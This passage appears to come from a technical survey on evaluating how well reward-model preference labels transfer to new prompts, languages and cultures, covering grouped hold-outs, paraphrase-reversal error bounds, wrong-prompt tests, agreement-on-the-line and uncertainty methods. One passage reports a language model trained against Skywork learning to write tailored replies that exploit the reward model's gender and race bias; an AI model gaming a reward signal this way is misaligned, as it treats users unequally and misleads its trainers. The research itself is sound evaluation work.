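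The same automatic judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced the scores that the CRISP models learned from and graded the NormCompass test, so the NormCompass results are less independent than they look. The judge did agree with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. CultureForest has its own grading procedure, so the smaller gains there are better evidence. Both tests treat one norm as correct for a whole culture, and Yuan and colleagues warn against using the models to make assumptions about individuals.

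### Translation changes the language but not the culture

English-trained reward models often work in other languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* found this in 2024 with human judges, and Wu and Choudhury improved accuracy on questions they had translated from English. These results do not show that preferences also carry over between cultures.

Translated labels can't support that conclusion. They are still the English-speaking annotators' votes, so anyone who builds a translated dataset sets c to 1. A reward model that ignores culture could score 100%, and one that correctly predicted a different Korean preference would lose points.

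Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared their benchmark, CARB, with M-RewardBench, a translated version of a general English test. They trained a language model with each of 17 reward models and measured how well the resulting models handled cultural questions. The reward models' scores on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in performance on those questions, while their scores on CARB explained more than 60%. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts, for example, the reward model INF-ORM scored 90.4% on M-RewardBench but 70.7% on CARB.

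The reverse mistake is to use language as a stand-in for culture. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire. Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models to estimate both countries' ratings. A slope of 1 would mean that a model had fully recovered the measured differences. The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 with English prompts and from −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic ones. A culture term based on language would treat the two countries as one society, as CARB does when it gives a single score for Arabic.

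Prompting in the local language helped somewhat across a wider group of 16 societies. The models' correlations with the survey rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the differences between societies grew, though they were still smaller than in the survey. But the results were mixed when the researchers tested all combinations of four societies and four languages. Asking about each society in its own language brought the estimated differences closer to the survey in only two of the four models. Claude's estimated differences were about twice as large as in English but matched the survey no better. GPT-5's did not grow, and they matched the survey slightly less well.

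### Using a few labels from the right group

If the old dataset contains even a few labels from the user's own society, they can be worth more than a label on a nearly identical prompt from somewhere else. Suppose five labels from the second society favour blunt refusals, on prompts that have a similarity of only 0.5 to the new one and to each other. With the same kernel and noise as before, and a culture term of 0 for the first society, the predicted gap is

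−0.5 × 5 / (1.25 + 4 × 0.5) = −0.77

This prediction has the same magnitude as the mistaken one of 0.76, but the correct sign. Its variance is 0.62 rather than 0.278, and the higher value is appropriate for five loosely related labels.

*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) applies this idea to language models. It trains a separate transformer on the preferences of many groups. The transformer learns from these groups which preferences tend to go together, for instance that people who like blunt refusals also like blunt feedback. Given a few labelled prompts from a new group, it then predicts that group's preferences on unlabelled prompts without further training. But if the old dataset has no labels from the new group, the method still requires collecting a few.

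It also requires someone to decide what counts as a group, and countries are a convenient but poor choice. Suppose 60% of people in one country prefer the softened reply, and 40% do in another. The majorities are opposed, so the formula gives c = −1. But two people from the same country agree 52% of the time, and two from different countries agree 48% of the time. It would take more than a thousand independent pairs of each kind to tell those rates apart. Knowing a user's country raises the accuracy of guessing which reply they prefer from 50% to 60%, and a system that always gave people from the second country the blunt reply would give 40% of them the reply they didn't prefer.

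The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggests that real countries are divided over values in much this way. Smaller groups may be more uniform. SCPO, a 2026 method that Yuan and colleagues cite, is designed to balance a reward model's preferences across cultural subcommunities. But each smaller group has fewer labels, and a person can belong to several groups.

The user's description of the situation is usually better evidence than nationality. A detail like "my old friend Daniel, who hates fuss" is enough to choose the reply in any country. If the prompt gives no such details, a few of the user's own past choices are better than a national average, because they come from the person who will read the reply. The culture term is most useful when neither is available. Even then, its main value may be to widen the variance on labels from elsewhere, so that nobody assumes people share preferences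 just because their prompts are close in the embedding.

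## Testing with the labels already collected

The length scale, the embedding and the culture term all rely on assumptions about where preferences carry over. A developer can test many of these assumptions by hiding some of the old labels, training on the rest and counting how many hidden labels the model predicts correctly. But a high score can be misleading if the hidden prompts closely resemble the training prompts, or if the model picks the right reply without using the prompt at all. Hiding whole groups of similar prompts shows how much the score depends on close neighbours. Changing the prompts while keeping the replies shows what in a prompt affects the model's predictions.

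### Leaving out whole groups of prompts

The usual test set is a random tenth of the comparisons. If forty prompts ask for help turning down an invitation, about four of them end up in the test and the other 36 stay in training. The test then measures accuracy on prompts with dozens of close neighbours, while many of the prompts that users send later will have none. A grouped hold-out keeps all forty together:

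1. Put prompts with a common origin in the same group, such as turns from one conversation, translations, paraphrases and near-copies.
2. Cluster the groups by their prompt embeddings.
3. Divide the clusters into five sets. Train on four sets and predict the labels in the fifth, then repeat until each set has served as the test.
4. For each test prompt, record the cosine similarity to its nearest training prompt and whether the model predicted the label.
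5. Plot accuracy against that similarity.

The first step matters even for well-known datasets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the 519 validation prompts of HelpSteer2, a public set of rated replies, have only 511 different opening messages. They also removed 99 training pairs whose opening message also began a validation conversation.

Clustering can separate two nearly identical prompts that lie on either side of a cluster boundary, so after the split it is worth dropping any training prompts that are still very close to a test prompt.

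The figures below are invented. The second column gives the model's accuracy at each level of similarity, and the other columns show how the prompts are distributed in a random split, in a grouped hold-out and among users' new prompts.

| Cosine similarity to nearest training prompt | Accuracy | Random split | Grouped hold-out | Users' new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 74% | 70% | 0% | 15% |
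| 0.7 to 0.9 | 66% | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 58% | 8% | 45% | 35% |
| Below 0.5 | 53% | 2% | 25% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | | 71% | 59% | 62% |

The random split gives an accuracy of 71%, but the model is right on only 62% of users' prompts. The grouped hold-out gives 59%, which is a little too low because some of the users' prompts have close neighbours in the training set. The accuracy column is more useful than either average because the developer can measure how far new prompts lie from the training set without labels, then weight each accuracy by the share of users' prompts at that distance, which gives 62%. This assumes that a new prompt is as easy to predict as an old one at the same distance, which may be false if the new users come from another society.

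A random split contains too few distant prompts to measure accuracy on them precisely. If 2% of 1,000 test prompts are distant, the margin of error for accuracy on those 20 prompts is about 22 percentage points.

The curve can also fall because isolated prompts may be unusual requests on which any model would do badly. Researchers can separate the two explanations by training the model twice, once with the test prompts' neighbours in the training set and once without, and testing it on the same prompts both times. Both training sets should be the same size, so the second run needs labels from elsewhere to replace the missing neighbours. If accuracy is 74% with the neighbours and 65% without them, the neighbours contributed nine percentage points.

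Sometimes the curve is flat: a model that scores 70% at every distance does transfer, but its accuracy doesn't depend on how similar the prompts are. It may be relying on people's tendency to prefer longer replies, which Verhoeven and colleagues found to be common in reward models. Two baselines help detect this: a rule that always picks the longer reply, and a model trained on the replies without their prompts.

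The margin of error should reflect the number of clusters as well as the number of comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons in 20 equal clusters, treating every comparison as independent gives a margin of about 2 points. If accuracy varies between clusters with a standard deviation of 10 points, the actual margin is more than 4 points.

The held-out groups can also be annotators or countries. Holding out all the labels from some annotators tests whether a preference carries over to other people. If the dataset covers several countries, training on all but one and testing on the one left out gives some idea of what would happen in a new country. The agreement-by-similarity curve described earlier should come first, because it checks whether the labels themselves carry over, and no model can do well where they don't.

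Regrouping the dataset can't hold out prompts that a borrowed reward model was already trained on. The training data of one model that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested contained 94 of the 511 opening messages in HelpSteer2's validation set. A grouped hold-out also can't detect a quirk that runs through the whole dataset, because the held-out groups have it too. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, every correct solution puts the final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one reward model fell from above 95% to 73%.

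### Rewording the prompt

The next test measures how often the model changes its preference when the prompt is paraphrased and both replies stay the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They use it when they don't know the right output for either input but know how the two outputs should be related.

The number of reversals gives a lower bound on the model's error rate, without any labels. Suppose people prefer the same reply under both wordings. If the model picks B under one wording and A under the other, exactly one of those choices is wrong. If it picks the same reply twice, both choices are right or both are wrong. Let f be the share of comparisons that reverse and w the share in which the model is wrong both times. Then

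error under the first wording + error under the second = f + 2w

average error = f/2 + w ≥ f/2

A reversal rate of 18% therefore means an average error of at least 9%. The developer can calculate this minimum for new prompts that nobody has judged, if each has two replies to compare.

The bound can't show that a model with few reversals is accurate, because w can be as high as 1 − f. A reversal rate of 18%, for example, is compatible with any average error from 9% to 91%. A model that always picks the longer reply never reverses, since rewording the prompt doesn't change the length of the replies. If people prefer the longer reply 60% of the time, this model is wrong 40% of the time. Agreement between different models doesn't show that they are accurate either, because they can make the same mistake.

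If the original prompts have labels, the developer can also compare accuracy before and after rewording. Accuracy usually falls by less than the reversal rate because some reversals correct errors. For example, if 120 of 1,000 predictions change from right to wrong and 60 change from wrong to right, the reversal rate is 18% but accuracy falls by 6 points. The fall in accuracy is the better measure of harm, but it understates instability, which the reversal rate measures better.

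#### What happens to reward models when the text changes

Wu and colleagues report that accuracy falls on their benchmark, reWordBench, which makes 28 kinds of change to RewardBench's prompts and replies. Some are mechanical, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks or putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, including typing errors, paraphrases, and text that has been passed through speech software or translated into Spanish and back. A few are deliberately distracting, such as copying the better reply into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.

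All ten reward models tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven models that assign numerical scores, the most accurate one on the original text was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who chooses a reward model by its score on a standard benchmark may therefore not get the one that is most accurate on other wordings.

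These results don't isolate the effect of rewording a prompt, because the paraphrase test also rewords both replies. Paraphrasing the replies can remove the difference that people cared about. If a language model turns "I can't come on Saturday" into "I'm afraid I won't be able to make it on Saturday", the blunt reply to Daniel is no longer very blunt. A test of whether a label carries over to another prompt has to keep the replies fixed.

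Wu and colleagues also tried to train a more consistent model. They had a language model paraphrase each reply in the training data, then added a penalty to the usual loss:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here, s is the human rating, ỹ is the paraphrased reply, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares this model with one trained in the ordinary way.

| Part of RewardBench | Training | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy after changes | Fall from paraphrasing alone |
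|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ordinary | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Chat | With penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 points |
| Hard chat | Ordinary | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Hard chat | With penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 points |
| Safety | Ordinary | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Safety | With penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 points |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |
| Reasoning | With penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 points |

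The penalty helped with many changes that were not in the training data, such as typing errors and distracting text. On hard chat and reasoning, though, it barely helped with paraphrases, the only kind of change in the training data. In the safety rows, the model's accuracy changed less with the penalty but was lower both before and after the changes, so consistency can be a misleading goal.

When Wu and colleagues used each model to pick the best of 64 replies or to train a language model, an AI judge preferred the results from the model with the penalty in up to 59% of cases, so the extra consistency helped in practice. But in early experiments, paraphrasing the prompts worked less well than paraphrasing the replies, so this is not evidence that training on reworded prompts helps labels carry over. Anyone who trains on paraphrases should write the test paraphrases with a different method,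 because otherwise the test will mostly measure whether the training worked.

#### Consistent rankings and correct ones

Zhou and Li reworded only the prompts, so their benchmark, RMGAP, is closer to the procedure above. They count a reward model as consistent if it ranks a task's four replies in the same order under all three wordings of the prompt.

More accurate models were often no more consistent. Two implicit reward models chose correctly in about 55% of pairs, barely better than guessing, but were consistent in 56% and 59% of cases. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, had the best pairwise accuracy (70%) but was about as consistent as those two (58%). Qwen3-235B, a large language model, was almost as accurate as Skywork when Zhou and Li asked it to write out a full ranking, but it was consistent in only 16% of cases.

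Similar reasoning gives a lower bound on error for whole rankings, although the f/2 bound doesn't apply to them directly. Four replies make six pairs, so ranking them under three wordings makes 18 comparisons. If the three rankings differ, at least one of those comparisons is wrong. Skywork's rankings differed in 42% of cases, so its error rate is at least 42% / 18, or about 2.3%. Its actual error rate on the pairs that Zhou and Li scored was 30%. A valid bound can therefore be far below the true error rate, which makes it unsuitable as an estimate.

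Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results look much more reassuring, but they don't show that preferences stay the same when a prompt is reworded. They scored the same replies under three paraphrases of each prompt and found that wording accounted for only 1% to 5% of the total variation in scores. That total includes the large differences between prompts and between good and bad replies, while a comparison may depend on a small gap. At 5%, rewording shifts a score by about 0.22 standard deviations. If two replies are 0.3 standard deviations apart, and their scores shift independently and normally, the preference will reverse on about 17% of rewordings. At 1%, it will reverse on about 2%. Any shift that affects both replies equally cancels, so the real reversal rates may be lower. It is better to count the reversals directly.

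### When the paraphrase changes the meaning

The f/2 bound depends on the paraphrase leaving people's preference unchanged. If the new wording is "Break it to Daniel that I can't come", a model that switches to the softer reply may be right. If m is the share of paraphrases that really do reverse people's preference, then at most m of the reversals are justified, and the rest contain one error each. The bound becomes

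average error ≥ (f − m) / 2

With a reversal rate of 18%, the minimum error is 9% if every paraphrase preserves the preference, 7% if 4% of them reverse it, and 4% if 10% do. If m, the share of paraphrases that reverse the preference, might be as large as f, the reversal rate, the test gives no evidence of error.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give some idea of how often paraphrasing goes wrong. They had an 8-billion-parameter language model paraphrase prompts and asked a larger model whether each paraphrase still set the same task. The larger model accepted 90% of the 1,407 paraphrases. The 10% rejection rate probably overstates m, because a prompt can change its meaning without changing which reply is better. Leaving out the rejected paraphrases also made almost no difference to the average shift in scores. But the larger model may have missed subtle changes, which matter most for prompts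 that look alike.

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms as the model improves. In a hypothetical test that flags every reversal across 1,000 paraphrases, 40 of the paraphrases change which reply people prefer. A mediocre model reverses its preference on 180 paraphrases, and 30 of those reversals correctly follow the new meaning, so 17% of the alarms are false. A much better model reverses on only 50, and 35 of those reversals are correct, so 70% of the alarms are false. Training the model to remove those 35 reversals would teach it to ignore meaning.

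Filtering paraphrases by embedding similarity is a weak safeguard. Wu and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original text for back-translation and a few other changes, and Zhou and Li also filtered by similarity. This removes garbled text but can't catch the kind of one-word reversal that Frias found. It is better for a person to read a sample of the paraphrases, starting with those that caused reversals. The reader only decides whether the two prompts ask for the same thing, so this doesn't produce new preference labels. The sample should also include some paraphrases that caused no reversal, to find changes of meaning that the model missed.

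Long prompts are harder to test this way. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski couldn't get a valid paraphrase for 50 of their 519 prompts. Those 50 had a median length of 113 words, compared with 40 for the rest, and half of them came from longer conversations. A paraphrase test can therefore leave out many of the prompts that have one important detail among several paragraphs.

Close comparisons also complicate the test, because people have no firm preference for the model to keep. If ten annotators split five to five on the original prompt, a reversal isn't a concern. When the old dataset has several votes per comparison, it makes sense to report reversals separately for pairs with a clear majority.

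### Changing the prompt so that the preference should change

A model that always picks the longer reply passes every rewording test. To detect this, the developer has to change the prompt in a way that should affect which reply is better.

#### Wrong prompts

The easiest change is to attach a reply to the wrong prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with the replies in HelpSteer2, scoring each one under its own prompt, four random prompts from the dataset, and three machine-written prompts on a related task. The table gives their results for three of the six main reward models.

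| Reward model | Own prompt scored above all four random ones | Average fall, random prompt | Average fall, related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 99% | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| ArmoRM | 99% | 3.65 | 1.90 |
| Tulu 3 | 88% | 1.09 | 1.08 |

The falls in score are measured in standard deviations of the original scores, and random guessing would give 20% in the second column. The models' scores evidently depend on the prompt, at least enough to fall when a reply answers a different question.

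The prompt offset could distort this test, because a reply's own prompt might have a higher score level than the others. To check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced all the replies with one stock sentence. The original prompt then beat the four random ones only 19% to 21% of the time, as expected by chance, so offsets can't explain the results for random prompts. They do explain some of the results for related tasks, where two of the seven models in this check scored the stock sentence highest under the original prompt in 43% and 47% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

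However, a large fall doesn't show that the model uses the prompt to compare two replies. Both replies to Daniel are useless as answers to a request for a soup recipe, and a model could lower both scores by 3 without changing the gap between them. A more informative test for reusing labels is to shuffle the prompts and measure how many of the old labels the model still predicts. If accuracy were 72% with the right prompts and 68% with shuffled ones, 18 of the 22 points above guessing would remain without the right prompt, so the model would mostly be applying preferences that don't depend on the prompt. That might be fine if the labels mostly reflect general quality, but it would not be evidence that the model adapts preferences to similar prompts.

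Another test is to replace every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this on an older dataset, HelpSteer, and compared each prompt's average model score with its average human rating. The correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, but between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. Without the real prompts, the scores barely reflected which questions had received good answers. Replies to the same prompt still had similar scores under the fixed instruction, so part of what looks like a prompt offset must come from something those replies share, such as their topic. Like the fall in scores, these results concern score levels rather than preferences within a prompt. The researchers also warn that the fixed instruction may be unlike anything in the models' training data.

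#### One relevant detail

Real users' prompts differ in details, and RMGAP tests whether reward models respond to those details. For each task, it keeps the same four replies and changes the prompt so that each reply is the best one in turn. A model that ignores the prompt always ranks the replies in the same order, so it picks the best of four in exactly 25% of cases and is right on exactly 50% of pairs.

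Qwen3-235B picked the best of four replies most often, 49.27% of the time, followed by Skywork at 49.16%. Skywork's accuracy on pairs was 70%, so if its errors on the three pairs for each prompt were independent, it would have picked the best reply only about 34% of the time (0.7³). Its errors must therefore be concentrated on certain prompts, where it probably misjudges what the user wants and ranks several wrong replies too high.

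Skywork scored 99% when the wrong prompt came from an unrelated conversation but only 70% when the prompt asked for a different style. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap suggests that passing the wrong-prompt test is weak evidence of how well a model handles similar prompts. RMGAP covers only English text, and its replies differ in style but not in culture or correctness.

#### Details that should usually make no difference

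Some details should change the preference on one prompt but not on another. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man, and sorted them by whether the answer should change. The answer should stay the same for 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, and differ for 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Either would be reasonable for the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date. A test that counted every difference as a mistake would wrongly penalize the model on up to a third of the pairs.

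For the pairs where the answer should stay the same, Demir and colleagues generated 16 replies to each prompt and used Skywork-Reward-V2 to score each reply under both versions. They kept only replies without words that would need changing, so both scores were for identical text. The table shows how much higher the score was under the white or male version of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Replies written for the white or male version | Replies written for the Black or female version | Average |
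|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.331 | +0.153 | +0.24 |
| Gender | +0.379 | +0.088 | +0.24 |

The average advantage of 0.24 behaves like a prompt offset and cancels in comparisons, but the difference between the first two columns does not. When one reply was written for a man and another for a woman, changing the prompt from the female to the male version moves the gap between them by an average of 0.379 − 0.088 = 0.29 in favour of the first reply. If the gap was smaller than that, the preference may reverse, even though the request is the same and neither reply contains a gendered word.

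A shift like this may matter more in training than in a single comparison. When Demir and colleagues trained a small language model to earn high scores from the Skywork reward model, its answers became more helpful, but AI judges found that the answers also treated the two versions of a prompt less equally. The language model had apparently learned to write the tailored replies to which Skywork gave higher scores.

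Deciding which details should matter takes human judgement. Demir and colleagues worked out rules with experts and had a language model apply them, and they acknowledge that the rules contain contestable views. They also judged what a good answer should contain, not which of two replies people would prefer. If a developer changes "Daniel" to "my old friend Daniel" and declares that the preference should reverse, the developer is guessing what people would prefer. Counting that guess as a correct answer would in effect add a new label.

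#### Finding reversals in the old labels

The old labels may already contain suitable tests. The developer can search them for pairs of prompts that have a cosine similarity above 0.9 and corresponding replies, but opposite preferences. The developer then keeps one prompt from each pair in the training set and holds out the other. A model that copies the preference from the most similar training prompt will get the held-out one wrong. For comparison, the developer can run the same test on equally similar prompts whose labels agree.

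Suppose the model is right on 90% of the held-out prompts whose neighbour has the same label, but on only 20% of those whose neighbour has a different label. It is mostly copying the neighbour's label. If only one neighbour in twenty has a different label, the model's overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 20 = 86.5%, which would look excellent in a random split.

Single votes are too unreliable for this search. If two annotators agree on the same prompt only 78% of the time, 22% of perfectly matched pairs will have conflicting labels by chance, and a model is right to ignore those conflicts. The search should include only prompts where several people voted and a clear majority agreed. This may leave very few pairs, perhaps too few to report a percentage, but reading ten of them can still show which details the model misses.

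If the dataset records the annotators' countries, the test can change only the country and keep the text the same. It uses prompts on which clear majorities in two countries chose opposite replies, and the model predicts the preferred reply for each country. A model without a culture input will make the same prediction for both countries, so exactly half of its predictions will be right.

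## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled prompts

Unlabelled prompts from new users are very easy to collect. Several methods, including the distance weighting in the previous section, use them to estimate a reward model's accuracy before anyone has judged a reply. Every such method needs an assumption that connects the new prompts to the old ones.

For example, two societies could send the same prompts, receive the same pairs of replies and always prefer opposite replies. A reward model that is right 75% of the time for the first society is right 25% of the time for the second. The prompts, replies and model's scores are identical, so any calculation that uses only these must give the same estimate for both societies, however many unlabelled prompts it includes. An estimate of 75% is 50 points too high for the second society. The safest estimate is 50%, which is 25 points off for both and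 doesn't help the developer.

The survey of everyday norms found that real societies agree far more than these two, but the same problem arises on any topic where preferences reverse. The minimum error of f/2 from rewording prompts holds for both societies, so it can't distinguish them.

### Agreement between models

If several reward models trained on the same labels agree with one another less often on new prompts than on old ones, they are probably less accurate on the new prompts too. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used this idea to estimate accuracy numerically, using hundreds of image classifiers.

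An earlier team had found that a network's accuracy on new data often lies on a straight line when plotted against its accuracy on familiar data. The line appears on the probit scale, which converts a percentage with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Fitting that line takes labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that whenever accuracy follows a line, the agreement between pairs of networks follows almost the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. The procedure for reward models would be:

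1. Measure each model's accuracy on old labels held back from training.
2. For every pair of models, measure how often they choose the same reply on old prompts and on new ones.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line through them.
4. Use the line to convert each model's old accuracy into a predicted new one.

For example, suppose agreement falls from 0.80 to 0.70 for one pair of models and from 0.90 to 0.80 for another. On the probit scale, these rates are 0.8416 and 0.5244 for the first pair, and 1.2816 and 0.8416 for the second. The line through them has

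slope = (0.8416 − 0.5244) / (1.2816 − 0.8416) = 0.721

intercept = 0.5244 − 0.721 × 0.8416 = −0.082

A model with 75% accuracy on old prompts has a probit value of 0.674. The line gives 0.721 × 0.674 − 0.082 = 0.404 for the new prompts, which converts back to an accuracy of about 66%.

Two points always lie on a line, so a real application needs more models to show whether the line fits. On the eight image datasets where a line did fit, the best version of the method was off by about 1.5 percentage points on average, and by 3.9 on the worst dataset. On two others, including images of cancer tissue, it was off by about 5 points. Agreement was only weakly correlated on those two, so the developer would have had a warning.

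The agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks. Their slopes differed for other predictors, including kernel classifiers and nearest neighbours. The method therefore may not work for someone who transfers labels with a Gaussian process or by neighbour voting.

#### Fine-tuned models make the same mistakes

Baek and colleagues mostly used networks trained from scratch or for a long time. Developers usually fine-tune reward models briefly from a pretrained language model, so several reward models can inherit the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making such models differ: changing the random starting weights in the last layer, the order of the training examples, or the random subset of examples used.

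The table gives the average error of the predictions for fine-tuned language models, as a percentage of the true score. The models answer questions about a text in the first two tests and decide whether one sentence follows from another in the third.

| How the models differed | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random last layer | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of examples | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
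| Random 10% of examples | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only the random last layer reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the models agreed almost as often on new data as on old, so the predicted accuracy was too high. Using several base models (Llama, GPT and OPT) also worked on language tasks. Combining this with random last layers gave errors of 3.6%, 3.6% and 2.9% on the three tests.

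Neither paper tested reward models, so the error rates they report are not evidence about preference labels. An explicit reward model normally has a new last layer, whose starting weights the developer can vary. An implicit one has no new layer, so the developer would have to use several base models instead. Preference comparisons also have only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong must choose the same reply, whereas two image classifiers can choose different wrong labels. Agreement may therefore hide more mistakes in preference data than in image classification.

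The developer can first test the method on old labels by treating one held-out cluster as the new prompts and comparing the predicted accuracy with the measured accuracy. If the predictions are poor even on that cluster, they are unlikely to be better on prompts from new users.

#### When every model has learned the same wrong preference

That trial won't detect an error that all the models share. Suppose all the labels come from one society and the new prompts from another. The new prompts resemble the old ones, so the models agree as often as before. The fitted line then has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and the predicted accuracy stays at 75%.

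Now suppose people in the new society prefer the opposite reply on 60% of these prompts, and the model's ordinary mistakes are equally common whether or not the preference reverses. The model is right on 75% of the prompts where the preference stays the same, but on only 25% of those where it reverses. Its overall accuracy is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 25% = 45%.

| | Old prompts | New prompts, ordinary shift | New prompts, shared cultural error |
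|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, first pair | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Agreement, second pair | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Predicted accuracy | | 66% | 75% |
| True accuracy | 75% | about 66% | 45% |

Baek and colleagues recommend checking that agreement lies on a line, but this check also misses the problem, because here agreement lies exactly on one. Varying the last layer or the base model doesn't help if every model has learned the old society's preferences. A 60% reversal would be extreme across all topics, but is easier to imagine on a narrow one, such as how to turn down a friend.

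Disagreement between models gives a minimum error, as reversals did in the rewording test. If two models agree on 70% of comparisons, their average error is at least 15%.

### Uncertainty in the scores

Another approach uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. The two are equal if the reward model is calibrated on the new prompts, meaning that it is right on 70% of the comparisons where it gives one reply a 70% chance of being preferred, and likewise for every other probability. For the image classifiers of Baek and colleagues, this estimate was off by 2 to 13 percentage points on nine of ten datasets and by 66 points on the tenth.

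Better measures of uncertainty might help. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods for reward models, each of which gives a score and a margin on either side of it:

- **An ensemble of small networks** shares one language model's embeddings, and the margin depends on how much the networks' scores vary.
- **An ensemble of adapters** works similarly, but each member also adjusts the language model's own layers.
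- **Random dropout** repeatedly switches off random parts of an implicit reward model's final representation and measures how much the scores change.
- **A Bayesian linear head** calculates the score as a weighted sum of the embedding and derives the margin from the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

The researchers trained these models on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. They ranked the methods by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback.

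The starting model had a larger effect than this choice. Both methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it was already a reward model, trained on about 26 million comparisons. Starting from a reward model is therefore useful for someone with a small label set, but it relies on the preferences of other people, who may not resemble the new users.

For two typical models, all four methods had an expected calibration error below 0.1. This error is the average gap between the predicted probability of a choice and how often people made it. It would be 0.1 if, for instance, people made the choice in 70% of the comparisons where the predicted probability was 80%. The error in the upper and lower limits on those probabilities was below 0.01, but this measure counts only the cases where the true rate falls outside the limits. Limits of 0% and 100% would have zero error, so a low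 error doesn't show that the limits are informative.

These results also required RewardBench's labels. The methods were fairly well calibrated on this one public test, and a developer would have to assume that the same holds for the new prompts.

#### Offsets can look like uncertainty

The spread of an ensemble's scores can suggest uncertainty even when its members predict the same preferences. Suppose one member scores the softened and blunt replies to Daniel 2.0 and 0.6, and another scores them 7.0 and 5.6. Both give a gap of 1.4, but the softened reply's scores have a standard deviation of 3.5, which comes entirely from the prompt offset.

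*RewardUQ* reduces this problem with the same kind of centring penalty that Xu and colleagues used for pseudo-labels. A developer who only wants to predict preferences can avoid the problem more directly by measuring how much the gap varies. In this example, the gap does not vary at all.

#### Why a nearby reversal goes unnoticed

The Bayesian head's formula shows why even a good uncertainty estimate can miss a reversed preference:

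u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

Here u is the uncertainty in the score of a new reply, and z is the embedding of that reply with its prompt. The sum runs over the labelled comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected replies, and λ sets the strength of the prior. If an annotator had made the opposite choice, z⁺ and z⁻ would swap and their difference would change sign, but the formula multiplies the difference by itself, so the sign disappears. Reversing every label in the dataset would therefore leave every uncertainty unchanged, just as it would the variance of a Gaussian process with numerical labels.

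The uncertainty therefore depends on which comparisons people judged, but not on what they preferred, so labels about acquaintances also lower it for "my old friend Daniel". An ensemble has a similar weakness, because its members all learned from the same nearby labels.

Ensembles can also fail to detect prompts that are far from the labelled ones. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested an ensemble of five reward models and a Bayesian model with several scoring heads. Both gave roughly the same uncertainty for ordinary chat as for unfamiliar mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese and Japanese. The paper's proposed method predicts a range of scores for each reply and measures how much it overlaps with the ranges for other replies. This method was noticeably more uncertain on the unfamiliar data.

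Even this better measure doesn't show whether the preferences are right. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, the model's uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preference. Its confidence reflected how consistent the labels were with one another, and labels from a single society can be very consistent but wrong for everyone else.

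### Searching for the prompts where models disagree

Disagreement between reward models can also help a developer choose which prompts to look at. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) search a large set of unlabelled prompts for the comparisons on which the models differ most, then ask a judge which reply is better.

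They drew 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, which they had rewritten in case the reward models had already seen them, and had five language models answer each one. Ten reward models scored all the replies, and Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two reward models R and S and replies A and B, the discrepancy is

| [R(A) − R(B)] − [S(A) − S(B)] |

If reward model R scores A 0.5 higher than B and reward model S scores A 0.3 lower than B, the discrepancy is 0.8. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they kept the ten comparisons with the largest discrepancies, 450 in total.

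The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic. Luo and colleagues checked its choices on 200 comparisons against the majority vote of three language researchers, and 94.5% matched. Two other language models agreed with the researchers almost as often. The final ranking of the reward models depends on how often each one matched the judge's choice when the model it was compared with did not.

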